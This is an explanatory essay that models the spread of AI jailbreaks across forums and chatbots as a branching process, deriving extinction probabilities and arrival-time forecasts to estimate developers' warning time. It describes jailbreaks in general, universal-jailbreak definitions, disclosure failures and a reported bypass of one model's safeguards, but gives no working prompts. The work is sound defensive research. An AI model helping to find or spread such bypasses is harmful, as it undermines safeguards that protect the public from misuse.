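# How fast a jailbreak spreads across AI platforms, and how much warning developers get: arrival times from branching processes

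## Background: what spreads, and how a branching process describes it

Companies that release AI models add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using separate filters to block them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. Someone who finds one can keep it secret, sell it, report it to the developer or pass it on. If people pass it on, it may turn up on other forums and be used on other AI models.

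A jailbreak's early spread resembles that of an epidemic. One person knows it, then a few do, and then it either reaches thousands or dies out. Mathematicians describe this early stage with a branching process, a model in which each individual produces a random number of further individuals. The model gives the probability that a new infection dies out by itself and the probability distribution of the time until the first case appears somewhere else. For a jailbreak, that distribution helps estimate how many days a developer has between learning of it and seeing it reach the next platform. Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to jailbreaks, so its numbers for them are only illustrative until someone measures the rates.

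### Jailbreaks and other techniques

There is little disagreement about the basic definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes jailbreaks in its draft severity framework of summer 2026 as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early study of jailbreaks circulating online, uses much the same idea.

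"Universal jailbreak" is a looser term. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses it for a recipe that someone can reuse to carry out a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model, not just to get a single toxic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, require consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires a success rate above 75 percent in at least one domain of misuse. This last definition is the easiest to apply, but a jailbreak that works only for cyberattacks can meet it.

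The leaderboard's testers found numerous universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, cite a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. One group's failure to find a jailbreak doesn't rule one out, because other people may be searching differently.

Jailbreaks at the other end of the scale hardly matter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes minor ones, which unblock only requests that are refused because the filters are set too cautiously, and narrow harmful ones, which unblock some specific dangerous behaviour.

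None of these definitions requires that a jailbreak work on a second company's model. "Universal" refers to the range of requests a jailbreak works for, and a universal jailbreak may not work on any other model. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores the two properties separately, with one dimension for how many models and vendors a technique affects and another for how flexibly an attacker can adapt it to new purposes. The range of models and vendors limits where a jailbreak can spread, while flexibility probably affects how many people want it, and so how fast it spreads.

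People also pass on methods of misuse that don't require a bypass, such as a fraud scheme built on replies that a chatbot would give to anyone. The same mathematics applies to both, so *technique* here means either a jailbreak or one of these other methods. A *carrier* is a person who knows the technique and may pass it on. Carriers can also meet offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

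### Two networks

A technique can spread "across platforms" in two senses. People exchange techniques in *venues*, meaning forums, chat servers and websites. They use them on *AI services*, meaning chatbots and programming interfaces. (*Platform* covers both where the difference does not matter.)

Shen and colleagues studied both networks. In the first, they gathered prompts from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites where users post prompts. Of the 15,140 prompts they collected from December 2022 to December 2023, 1,405 were jailbreaks. In the second, they measured how well six language models, including GPT-4, withstood these jailbreaks.

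Two venues are close in their network if many people frequent both, while two AI services are close in theirs if jailbreaks that work on one tend to work on the other. Copying a prompt from a Reddit forum to a Discord server brings it to a new venue, though it may still work only on ChatGPT. A reader of the same forum who tries it successfully on a rival chatbot has brought it to a new service without bringing it to a new venue.

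How easily techniques cross the second network is uncertain. Summarising earlier work, *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) states that jailbreak prompts often transfer between models, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses the models share. But safeguards vary widely. Davies reports that some providers' latest models took his team around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours, and the leaderboard's results fall into two tiers. A technique that transfers often may still fail on the services that guard the most dangerous capabilities, so an average transfer rate across all services would be a poor guide to whether it will work on any particular one.

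### Six events, and the warning time between two of them

It is tempting to speak of the date of a jailbreak, but there are at least six dates.

The timeline begins with discovery, which can itself be disputed. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. First sharing occurs when the discoverer tells someone else, which may never happen.

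Notice is the moment when the developer learns enough about the technique to act on it. Sending a report does not guarantee this. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product reporting, which lets a user flag a bad reply but not describe the method that produced it.

First arrival elsewhere happens when the first carrier appears on a given other platform. If the platform is an AI service, that carrier has to get the technique to work there. The *arrival time* is the time from discovery to this event. Wide use begins when the number of carriers reaches a size the analyst has chosen, and the time until then is a *first-passage time*. A working fix comes last, if at all, and public knowledge of a technique does not guarantee one. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an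 evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The Fable 5 case shows how far apart in time these events can be. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of their report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, though the company had by then reviewed a demonstration of the technique. Anthropic shut off access for all users within hours of the directive. It restored access on July 1, more than two weeks later, after adding a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's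 account gives no date for the discovery and mentions no spread from person to person, so the case is not evidence of how fast jailbreaks spread.

*Warning time* is the time from when the developer notices a technique to when it reaches the platform or group of people the developer is worried about. It is negative if the technique gets there before the developer notices it. *Response time* is the time from when the developer notices the technique to when a countermeasure works. Suppose somebody discovers a technique on day 0, the developer notices it on day 4, it reaches a second service on day 10, and a fix is ready on day 13. The warning time is six days and the response time is nine, so the fix is ready three days after the technique reaches the second service.

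Existing severity ratings capture only part of this. Anthropic's draft framework includes a discoverability axis, which gives a public technique the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential a zero. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A discoverability score describes how easily an attacker can get hold of a technique on the day it is scored. Working out how easy that will be a week later requires a rate of spread.

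### The Galton-Watson process

The simplest model of such spread, the Galton-Watson process, began as a question about surnames. In 1873 the English scientist Francis Galton asked readers of the *Educational Times* what proportion of surnames would disappear if each man had a random number of sons. The Reverend Henry William Watson sent a solution, and the two published a paper together the following year. The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had already published the correct answer in 1845. Biologists have since applied the process to mutant genes and outbreaks of disease, and physicists have applied it to nuclear chain reactions.

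For techniques it works as follows. The discoverer is generation 0, the people who learn the technique from the discoverer are generation 1, the people who learn it from them are generation 2, and so on. Each carrier produces a random number of new carriers: none with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, two with probability p₂. All carriers draw from the same probabilities, independently of one another. The mean number of new carriers per carrier is

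R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

and the expected size of generation n is Rⁿ. If R is 2, the tenth generation has 1,024 carriers on average.

That average conceals a great deal, because many techniques will never get to a tenth generation. The chance that a technique dies out, the extinction probability q, comes from the generating function

f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

Suppose that the line of spread beginning with any one new carrier dies out with probability s. If the discoverer recruits three people, all three lines die out with probability s³, since they are independent. Weighting each such power by the probability of that many recruits gives f(s), the probability that everything dies out. But each recruit is in the same position as the discoverer was, so the recruit's line and the discoverer's must have the same extinction probability. Hence

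q = f(q).

The value 1 always solves this equation, because the probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. Watson found only this solution, which implied that every surname would eventually die out. If R is 1 or less, there is no other solution and the technique is certain to die out, except in the trivial case where every carrier recruits exactly one person. If R is above 1, there is a second solution below 1, and this smaller solution is the extinction probability. This is because the technique has died out by generation 1 with probability f(0), by generation 2 with probability f(f(0)), and so on, and these probabilities rise from zero and converge to the smaller solution.

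### The same average, three different fates

Besides R, q depends on how unequally carriers recruit. Epidemiologists have a standard way of describing this. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea*, a study of a respiratory disease, sets out three candidate models for the number of new cases each individual causes. If every individual has the same expected number, the actual numbers follow a Poisson distribution. If all individuals transmit at the same rate but stay infectious for exponentially distributed lengths of time, the numbers follow a geometric distribution. The third model lets the expected number vary more freely between individuals and gives a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter k.

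The smaller k is, the more individuals differ in how many others they infect. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains that the distribution is geometric when k = 1 and approaches the Poisson as k grows without limit. When k is near zero, most people infect nobody or one other person and a few infect many, even if the mean is high, according to *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2*.

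Let R = 2 in all three models. For Poisson numbers, f(s) = e^(2(s − 1)), and solving q = f(q) numerically gives q ≈ 0.20. For geometric numbers, f(s) = 1/(1 + 2(1 − s)), so the equation becomes 2q² − 3q + 1 = 0. Its solutions are 1 and 0.5, and q is the smaller one, 0.5. For the negative binomial, *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* gives a formula for the individual probabilities, which leads to f(s) = (1 + R(1 − s)/k)^(−k). With k = 0.1, q is about 0.89.

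| New carriers per carrier (mean 2) | Probability that a carrier recruits nobody | Probability that the technique is dead by generation 2 | Probability that it ever dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Geometric | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

In the last row, roughly nine techniques in ten die out, even though the number of carriers doubles each generation on average. The probabilities imply that about 6 percent of carriers recruit ten or more people each and account for roughly 69 percent of all recruits. A technique that does not reach one of these carriers early usually dies out, most often within two generations.

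Because most techniques die out, the survivors have far more carriers than the overall average. If 100 techniques of this kind each start with one discoverer, the expected total by the tenth generation is 102,400 carriers. Only about 11 techniques still have any, so they average about 9,300 each. A surviving technique has probably had an unusually lucky start, so estimates based on techniques that became famous will tend to overstate how fast a new one is likely to grow in its first days.

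Jailbreaks are plausibly nearer the bottom row than the top, because large forums and popular accounts may let a few posts recruit far more people than the rest. The value k = 0.1 is an illustration, and nobody seems to have estimated k for jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found that most accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but this doesn't show how unequal the spread is, because a single post may recruit nobody or a thousand people.

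A figure like 0.89 is limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, extinction here means only that nobody is passing the technique on any more. The discoverer still knows it and can still use it. Second, the figure assumes a single initial carrier. If n independent carriers start out together, all their lines die out with probability qⁿ. For 20 carriers in the bottom row, that is about 0.10, so a technique will probably keep spreading if a post about it convinces 20 readers on its first day.

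### From generations to days

A developer needs arrival times in days, but generations have no fixed length, so the model has to run in continuous time. *Calculation of Epidemic Arrival Time Distributions using Branching processes* (Jamieson-Lane and Blasius, 2020) presents such a model for diseases that spread between airports. In any short interval, each infected person may infect another, recover, or travel.

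The *sharing rate* α is the number of new carriers that one carrier produces per day. The *loss rate* β is the daily rate at which a carrier stops passing the technique on, for example because the user gets bored or the account closes. If there are I carriers, the number rises by one during a short time dt with probability αI dt and falls by one with probability βI dt. Two other rates describe events that don't change this count. The *crossing rate* c is the daily rate at which one carrier takes the technique to a particular other platform, the counterpart of travel in an epidemic. The *detection rate* δ is the daily rate at which one carrier's activity brings the technique to the developer's notice.

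To find the extinction probability, consider the first thing that happens to the discoverer. With probability β/(α + β) it is a loss, and the technique is dead. With probability α/(α + β) it is a successful share, and then there are two carriers, whose lines must both die out. So

q = β/(α + β) + (α/(α + β)) q².

The solutions are 1 and β/α. When β is below α, the extinction probability is β/α. Otherwise it is 1. (Jamieson-Lane and Blasius use the same first-event reasoning to obtain the survival function, the probability that a disease has not yet arrived at a given place by a given time.)

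This agrees with the generation model. A carrier stays active for 1/β days on average and recruits α people per day, so R = α/β. The ratio β/α is therefore 1/R, which is the extinction probability when the number of recruits per carrier is geometric. Constant rates imply this geometric distribution, the middle row of the table. If the number of recruits varies much more among real carriers, the continuous model underestimates how often techniques fail early.

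The expected number of carriers after t days is e^(rt), where r = α − β is the *growth rate*. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 per day, R is 2, half of all techniques die out, r is 0.25 per day, and the expected number of carriers doubles every 2.8 days. If both rates are ten times smaller, R and the extinction probability stay the same, but doubling takes 28 days. If α is instead 1 and β is 0.75, the doubling time is still 2.8 days, but three in four techniques die out. A developer therefore cannot infer a technique's chance of survival from its growth rate alone, or the reverse.

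The continuous model also shows how soon a failing technique fails. The probability that it is dead by day t is

β(e^(rt) − 1)/(αe^(rt) − β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this comes to 0.45 after a week and 0.50 in the long run, so about nine in ten of the techniques that eventually die out do so within seven days. A technique still spreading after a week is therefore likely to keep spreading, as long as the rates stay the same. Surviving techniques also have about 2e^(rt) carriers on average, which puts them about one doubling time ahead of e^(rt).

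### What the model takes for granted

These results depend on three assumptions.

The model assumes that carriers act independently, because squaring q for two carriers is valid only if the fate of one line doesn't affect the other. But two carriers who post in the same forum compete for the same readers, and a moderator who deletes one thread may stop both.

The model assumes that rates stay constant. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius note that their derivation relies heavily on this assumption, which treats a person infected today exactly like one infected weeks ago, and they discuss how to relax it in an appendix. Constant rates are doubtful for jailbreaks, because novelty wears off, a news story can multiply the sharing rate overnight, and a fix removes most of the reason to share. The model is most credible before the developer responds, which is also when warning time accrues.

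Finally, the model assumes that there are always more people to reach, which epidemiologists call an effectively infinite susceptible population. We can estimate when this assumption fails in a single venue. Shen and colleagues report that one Reddit forum for jailbreaks had about 13,500 member accounts in 2023. At the illustrative rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the expected number of people who have ever learned the technique passes a tenth of that after about 26 days. From then on, if sharing stays inside the forum, more than one attempt in ten reaches somebody who already knows the technique, and it spreads more slowly than the formula predicts. The technique may well arrive elsewhere for the first time before that. The assumption is much harder to defend for wide use, which by definition comes when many of the people within reach already know the technique.

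## When the technique first reaches another platform

Suppose a technique is circulating on one forum, and a developer wants to know when somebody will first take it to another forum or get it to work on a different chatbot. Any one person who knows the technique is unlikely to do either on a given day. But the number of people who know it keeps growing, so the chance that someone has done so stays small at first and then climbs steeply.

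### Counting in generations

Let each carrier take the technique to the other platform with probability p, and let s(n) be the probability that nobody in generations 0 to n does so. Generation 0 contains only the discoverer, so s(0) = 1 − p.

For later generations, the discoverer must fail to cross, which has probability 1 − p, and so must everyone in the lines that begin with the discoverer's recruits. Each of those lines has had one generation fewer, so it produces no crossing with probability s(n − 1). Averaging over the possible numbers of recruits gives the generating function f, just as it did for the extinction probability:

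s(n) = (1 − p) f(s(n − 1)).

Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions in infectious disease*, derives a recursion of this form for the number of people an outbreak has infected by a given generation. Setting his variable to 1 − p gives the probability that none of those people crosses.

With a mean of two recruits per carrier and p = 0.01, the probability that the technique has arrived is 6.5 percent by generation 2, 30 percent by generation 5 and 50 percent by generation 10 if the number of recruits follows a geometric distribution. If recruitment is as unequal as in the earlier example with k = 0.1, the probabilities are 5, 11 and 13 percent. The expected number of carriers is the same in both cases, but in the second case far more techniques die out before anyone takes them to another platform. The probabilities eventually level off at 51 and 13 percent,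 slightly above the chances of survival, because a technique occasionally reaches another platform before it dies out on the original one.

### Following the first carrier

Let S(t) be the survival function, the chance of no arrival by time t. To get an answer in days, Jamieson-Lane and Blasius consider four possibilities for what the first carrier does in a very short interval dt.

| What the discoverer does during dt | Probability | Chance of no arrival in the t days after that |
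|---|---|---|
| Shares the technique with one more person | α dt | S(t)² |
| Stops passing it on | β dt | 1 |
| Takes it to the other platform | c dt | 0 |
| None of these | 1 − (α + β + c) dt | S(t) |

After a share there are two carriers, and both of their lines must fail to reach the other platform. Since they act independently, the probability is S(t) squared. After a loss nobody is left to carry the technique anywhere. After a crossing it has already arrived. Multiplying the last two columns together and adding up the rows gives S(t + dt). Subtracting S(t) and dividing by dt then gives

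dS/dt = α(S² − S) + β(1 − S) − cS, with S(0) = 1.

The first term is negative because S² is smaller than S. It accounts for new carriers, each of whom is another person who might cross. The second term is positive because a technique that dies out never arrives. The third term is the current carrier's own chance of crossing.

The equation contains no count of carriers, and it holds only while the rates stay constant. If the sharing rate changes, for example during a burst of news coverage, putting a time-varying α into the equation doesn't work. When Jamieson-Lane and Blasius tried this, the resulting "survival curve" rose in places, which is impossible. They instead give each carrier a starting date and solve backwards in time from each forecast date. This method handles only changes that don't depend on the spread itself, so it can't account for a developer who reacts to the technique.

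### Two platforms

If carriers never lose interest, β is zero and there is an exact solution. Writing u = 1/S turns the equation into du/dt = (α + c)u − α, which is linear, and solving that gives

S(t) = (α + c)/(α + c·e^((α + c)t)).

The mean arrival time is the area under this curve:

mean = ln(1 + α/c)/α.

By day t, the carriers have been active for an expected total of (e^(αt) − 1)/α carrier-days. This total equals 1/c at the mean arrival time given by the formula. So if a carrier crosses once in a thousand days on average, the mean arrival time is the day on which the expected total reaches a thousand carrier-days.

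Suppose the number of carriers doubles every day (α = 0.693) and c = 0.001 per day. The mean arrival time is then 9.4 days, by which time there are about 690 carriers on average. One arrival in twenty comes within 5.2 days, by which time there are about 37, and one in twenty takes more than 13.7 days.

If the number of carriers doubles every six hours instead, the mean arrival time falls to 2.9 days, and one arrival in twenty comes within 1.8 days. Growth is four times as fast, but the wait shrinks only by a factor of 3.3. Each carrier has less time to cross to another platform before the next doubling, so there must be more carriers before one is likely to take the technique there.

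When crossing is much rarer than sharing, the solution simplifies to a logistic curve:

S(t) ≈ 1/(1 + e^(α(t − μ))), where μ = ln(α/c)/α.

This is the S-shaped curve of population growth, turned upside down. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius obtain the same shape for networks of many places, as long as travel between them is rare. The standard deviation of the arrival time is π/(√3·α), or about 1.81/α, which is 2.6 days with daily doubling and about 16 hours with six-hourly doubling.

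The crossing rate doesn't appear in the standard deviation. Much of the uncertainty comes from the first few shares, since going from k carriers to k + 1 takes 1/(αk) days on average. The discoverer therefore waits nearly as long for a first recruit as the technique then takes to spread from two carriers to five. A slow start delays the technique's arrival on every other platform.

### Which errors matter most

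A forecast for a jailbreak would have to use rough guesses for α and c. The mean arrival times below show that one of these rates needs a more careful estimate than the other.

| Doubling time | Mean if c = 0.01 per day | Mean if c = 0.001 | Mean if c = 0.0001 | Standard deviation (rare crossing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.0 days | 2.9 days | 3.7 days | 0.7 days |
| 1 day | 6.1 days | 9.4 days | 12.8 days | 2.6 days |
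| 2 days | 10.3 days | 16.9 days | 23.5 days | 5.2 days |

Moving one column to the right makes crossing ten times rarer and delays the mean arrival time by ln(10)/α, or about 3.3 doubling times, so even a tenfold error in the crossing rate has a modest effect. A developer can also treat ten equally accessible platforms as one with ten times the crossing rate. If carriers reach each platform at a rate of 0.001, they reach the ten at a combined rate of 0.01, and the first arrival comes on average 6.1 days after discovery.

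An error in α rescales the whole forecast, including its spread. If carriers double every 12 hours but the developer assumes they double every day, the forecast mean arrival time is 9.4 days, when the true mean is 5.2. The forecast standard deviation is twice the true one. The forecast mean is slightly less than twice the true mean because α also appears inside the logarithm.

Jamieson-Lane and Blasius tested both kinds of error in simulated epidemics with an infection rate of 0.5 and a travel rate of 0.001. They made predictions with each rate five times too high, correct or five times too low, which gave nine combinations. In eight of the nine, the predicted arrival times at different places were roughly right relative to each other, but the predicted dates were wrong whenever the infection rate was wrong. They also changed the individual links at random, some by a factor of ten or more,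 and the errors were again modest. So a developer with one day for measurement should use it to measure the growth rate. A rough estimate of c is enough, and even α can be rough if the developer only wants to rank platforms by how soon the technique will reach them.

### Techniques that may die out

When β is above zero, some techniques never reach another platform, so the mean arrival time over all techniques is infinite. The useful quantity is the mean among techniques that survive. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius show that the arrival times of these techniques again follow a logistic curve, with r in place of α. They don't give a formula for the curve's centre, but it has a short derivation.

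Let P = 1 − S, the probability that the technique has arrived. The equation becomes

dP/dt = c(1 − P) + rP − αP².

While P is tiny, only c and rP matter, so P ≈ (c/r)(e^(rt) − 1), which soon becomes (c/r)e^(rt). Once P has grown well beyond c/r, the crossing term is negligible and the other two terms produce ordinary logistic growth towards a ceiling of r/α. That ceiling is the technique's chance of surviving. The logistic curve that joins up with the early one is

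P(t) ≈ (r/α)/(1 + (r²/(αc))·e^(−rt)).

Dividing by r/α leaves only the techniques that survive. Half of them have arrived when (r²/(αc))·e^(−rt) equals 1, and since the logistic curve is symmetric, this is also the mean:

mean given survival ≈ ln(r²/(αc))/r.

*Competing evolutionary paths in growing populations with applications to multidrug resistance* (Nicholson and Antal, 2018) proves the same formula for how long a growing colony of bacteria takes to produce its first drug-resistant cell. Cells divide, die and mutate at constant rates, just as carriers share the technique, lose interest in it and cross to another platform.

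If the expected number of carriers still doubles daily but α = 1.39 and β = 0.69, half of all techniques die out. With c = 0.001, the survivors arrive after 8.4 days on average, a day sooner than without loss, because they are the techniques that happened to spread faster than average early on. For epidemics that have survived their early stages, Jamieson-Lane and Blasius suggest the shortcut of setting β to zero and using the net growth rate in place of α. This gives the right spread of arrival times, but by the derivation above it makes the mean too late by ln(α/r)/r. The error is one doubling time when half of all techniques survive and two when a quarter do.

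Early arrivals are easier for a developer to forecast because the approximation (c/r)(e^(rt) − 1) requires estimates of only r and c, not of α and β separately. The chance of an arrival within 5.2 days is therefore about 5 percent in both examples, even though half of the techniques die out in one and none do in the other. Where half die out, the rest grow faster, and at this stage the two effects cancel.

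The first carrier to arrive may also fail to interest anyone. To find the mean time until the first arrival that takes hold, Nicholson and Antal multiply the crossing rate by the chance that spread from an arrival on the new platform doesn't die out. If that chance is one half, the mean is one doubling time later.

### Copying and travelling

The equation for travellers needs a change before it can describe techniques on more than two platforms. An infected passenger who flies from Paris to Istanbul leaves Paris, but someone who copies a prompt from Reddit to Discord can keep sharing it on Reddit.

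Let S_a be the survival function for a technique that starts on platform a, and let b be the platform of concern. For travellers, Jamieson-Lane and Blasius have

dS_a/dt = (β − αS_a)(1 − S_a) + Σ c(S_k − S_a), with S_b = 0.

The sum runs over every platform k that a carrier can reach from a, each with its own value of c. When a traveller moves from a to k, the chance of no arrival changes from S_a to S_k. When a sharer crosses, there is one carrier on each platform, and neither line may reach b. The chance changes from S_a to S_a·S_k, so the crossing term becomes

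c·S_a(S_k − 1).

If k is the platform of concern, S_k is zero and both versions reduce to −cS_a. All the results for two platforms therefore hold for copying as well as travelling.

The copying and moving versions differ only when a technique passes through an intermediate platform, and then by c·S_k(1 − S_a), which is never more than c. When crossing is rare, this term is tiny compared with the effect of sharing, and Nicholson and Antal found in simulations that the two versions gave very similar arrival times. The difference is modest even when crossing is frequent. For a route with one intermediate platform, no loss and c equal to α, solving both equations gives a mean arrival time of about 1.18/α for copying and 1.29/α for moving.

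Copying matters much more when there are many other platforms. Suppose a technique spreads slowly, with α = 0.1 and no loss, and carriers can take it to a hundred other platforms at a rate of 0.001 each. Carriers behave in the same way everywhere, and all can reach the platform of concern at a rate of 0.001. Travelling between the hundred platforms adds nobody to the total, so the mean arrival time is the usual ln(1 + α/c)/α, or 46 days. Each copy, though, creates a new carrier. The hundred crossing rates add up to 0.1, which doubles the effective sharing rate, and the mean falls to 27 days. The test is whether the total crossing rate to all platforms is a sizeable fraction of the growth rate. (If the developer estimated α by counting new carriers on every platform, it already includes the copies, and adding them again would count them twice.)

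In *Global disease spread*, Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008) simulated epidemics that pass through a hub city with many connections. The more connections the hub had, the later the disease reached any particular neighbour, because infected people might fly to other cities instead. A popular forum need not delay a jailbreak in this way, because one person can post the same prompt in five places in an afternoon.

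### Chains of platforms

Sometimes a technique can reach a chatbot only indirectly, perhaps because nobody on the original forum uses that chatbot but some members of a second forum do. Suppose carriers double daily on both forums, and the crossing rate is 0.001 from the first forum to the second and 0.001 from the second forum to the chatbot.

The technique reaches the second forum after 9.4 days on average. Solving the copying equation gives an average of 16.4 days for it to reach the chatbot. This is shorter than the 18.9 days found by counting the first step twice, because that sum assumes the technique spreads on the second forum from a single carrier. In fact, more carriers keep arriving from the first forum.

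For rare crossing, Nicholson, Cheek and Antal (2022), in *Sequential mutations in exponentially growing populations*, give a formula for any number of steps. If the growth and crossing rates are the same throughout, the mean arrival time after n steps is approximately

(1/r)·ln( r²(n − 1)! / (α·[ln(1/c)/r]^(n−1)·cⁿ) ).

With n = 1, this is the formula from two sections earlier, ln(r²/(αc))/r. In the example, the general formula gives 16.1 days for two steps, which is close to the exact figure, and 23.7 days for three, so each extra platform adds about a week.

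More surprisingly, they find that arrival times follow a logistic distribution with the same standard deviation after one step, two or ten. That standard deviation depends only on the growth rate at the start. If the rates hold, a forecast in days is therefore no less certain for a distant platform than for a near one. But, as Nicholson and colleagues point out for mutations, we can't infer the number of steps from the scatter in arrival times.

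The mean arrival time depends on how fast the technique spreads on the second forum. If members there never share it among themselves and only try it on the chatbot, the mean is the simple sum, 18.9 days. If they share it faster than members of the first forum do, the mean is less than 16.4 days. The standard deviation is 2.6 days in both cases, because the uncertainty comes from the start of the spread on the first forum.

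### Many routes at once

A technique can usually reach a platform by several routes. Nicholson and Antal give each route a weight and show that the weights add. A direct route's weight is its crossing rate. An indirect route's weight is the product of its crossing rates, divided, for each intermediate platform, by the starting platform's growth rate minus that platform's growth rate. This formula requires slower growth on the intermediate platforms than on the starting one. The total weight then replaces c in the formula for the mean arrival time. Doubling the total makes the mean earlier by one doubling time. A route's share of the total is the probability that the technique arrives by that route first.

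Indirect routes tend to have very small weights. Suppose a route passes through a forum where nobody shares, and the crossing rate is 0.001 at both steps. With daily doubling on the first forum, the route's weight is 0.001 × 0.001/0.693, or about 0.0000014. A direct route with a crossing rate of only 0.00001 would deliver the technique first about seven times in eight.

Many weak routes can together have the same effect as one strong route. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius constructed a network in which a disease could reach one destination through a single intermediate place and another through any of 80, with the same total travel rate. On average, it reached both destinations at the same time. With a travel rate of 0.01, it also reached the destination behind the 80 places sooner, on average, than it reached any particular one of them. With a travel rate of 0.00001, it reached the particular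 intermediate place sooner. If jailbreaks spread similarly, a developer who monitors one of 80 small forums may well see a technique there only after it has reached the chatbot.

An arrival on one platform helps predict arrivals on others, because a technique that starts spreading fast reaches every platform earlier. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius couldn't derive this connection from the survival function, which describes one destination at a time, but it follows from Nicholson and Antal's formula for the time between arrivals by two routes. For two platforms with the same crossing rate, the probability that the second arrival comes more than t days after the first is 2/(1 + e^(rt)). With daily doubling, half of all second arrivals come within 1.6 days of the first. A developer who learns that a technique has just spread to one rival's chatbot can expect it on a similarly exposed chatbot within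 days, even if the average time from discovery is more than a week.

### Smooth growth and the Gumbel distribution

Earlier work on epidemics used a simpler model of growth. Gautreau and colleagues let the number of infected people in the first city grow smoothly as e^(αt) and treated only travel as random. The chance of an arrival on any given day then rises exponentially, and the arrival time follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. In the notation used here, its mean is

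(ln(α/c) − 0.577)/α.

For daily doubling and c = 0.001, this comes to 8.6 days with a standard deviation of 1.9 days, compared with 9.4 days and a standard deviation of 2.6 days for the branching process.

Nearly all of the difference is in the late arrivals. Under both distributions, one arrival in twenty comes within 5.2 days. The slowest twentieth takes more than 11.0 days with smooth growth and more than 13.7 with the branching process, because smooth growth leaves out the techniques that spend several days with only two or three carriers. In the branching process without loss, the number of carriers after the first few days is approximately W·e^(αt), where W is a random number that reflects chance variation in the early spread and has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Averaging the Gumbel survival curve for smooth growth over W gives the logistic curve for the branching process.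 Since the two distributions agree on early arrivals, the Gumbel is adequate for a developer who cares about the earliest plausible date. It becomes accurate for late arrivals too if a technique starts with many carriers.

Gautreau and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the order in which a disease reaches different cities in a single outbreak. They simulated outbreaks starting in Hong Kong on a network of 2,400 airports and looked at pairs of cities whose estimated arrival times differed by more than 2/α. Three quarters of all pairs met this condition, and the disease reached the two cities in the predicted order more than 80 percent of the time. With daily doubling, 2/α is about three days. The order is harder to predict for platforms whose mean arrival times are closer than that. By the rule for adding weights, the predicted order is right about four times in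 five if the times are two days apart, and two times in three if they are one day apart.

### Effective distance

All these methods need a growth rate, which is the hardest thing to know at the start. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, proposed a way to do without it. They define the effective distance from one place to a connected one as

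d = 1 − ln P,

where P is the fraction of travellers leaving the first place who go to the second. If half of them go there, the distance is 1.7, and if one in a hundred does, it is 5.6. The logarithm is there because probabilities along a route multiply while distances should add. The distance between places with no direct connection is the length of the shortest route.

The arrival time is then the effective distance divided by a speed. The speed depends on the disease but is the same across the network, while the distances depend only on travel. If one city is twice as far away as another by this measure, the disease should take twice as long to get there, however infectious it is. In a simulated pandemic starting in Hong Kong, effective distance accounted for 97 percent of the variation in arrival times across 4,069 airports, and geographic distance for 34 percent. How well the method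 fits the real SARS and H1N1 epidemics is disputed. Brockmann and Helbing saw promise in extending it to the spread of rumours, which are closer to jailbreaks. For forums, P might be the fraction of one forum's cross-posts that go to another.

Jamieson-Lane and Blasius relate effective distance to the branching process. If travel is rare and one route dominates, the mean arrival time multiplied by α is roughly the sum of −ln γ − ln P over the steps of the route. Here γ is the total daily rate at which a person travels anywhere, so that c = γP. Effective distance has the same form, with 1 in place of −ln γ. But at a rate of 0.001 per day, −ln γ is 6.9, so effective distance adds far too little for each extra step when travel is rare.

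Effective distance can put the routes in the wrong order. Suppose each carrier on a forum takes a technique to other platforms at a total rate of 0.001 per day, a little below the range that Brockmann and Helbing estimated for air travel. One crossing in a hundred goes directly to a particular chatbot. Half go to a second forum, and half of the crossings from there go to the chatbot. The effective distance is 5.6 by the direct route and 3.4 through the second forum, so the indirect route appears much quicker. But with daily doubling, the copying equation gives a mean arrival time of 16.1 days by the direct route alone and 18.2 days by the indirect one.

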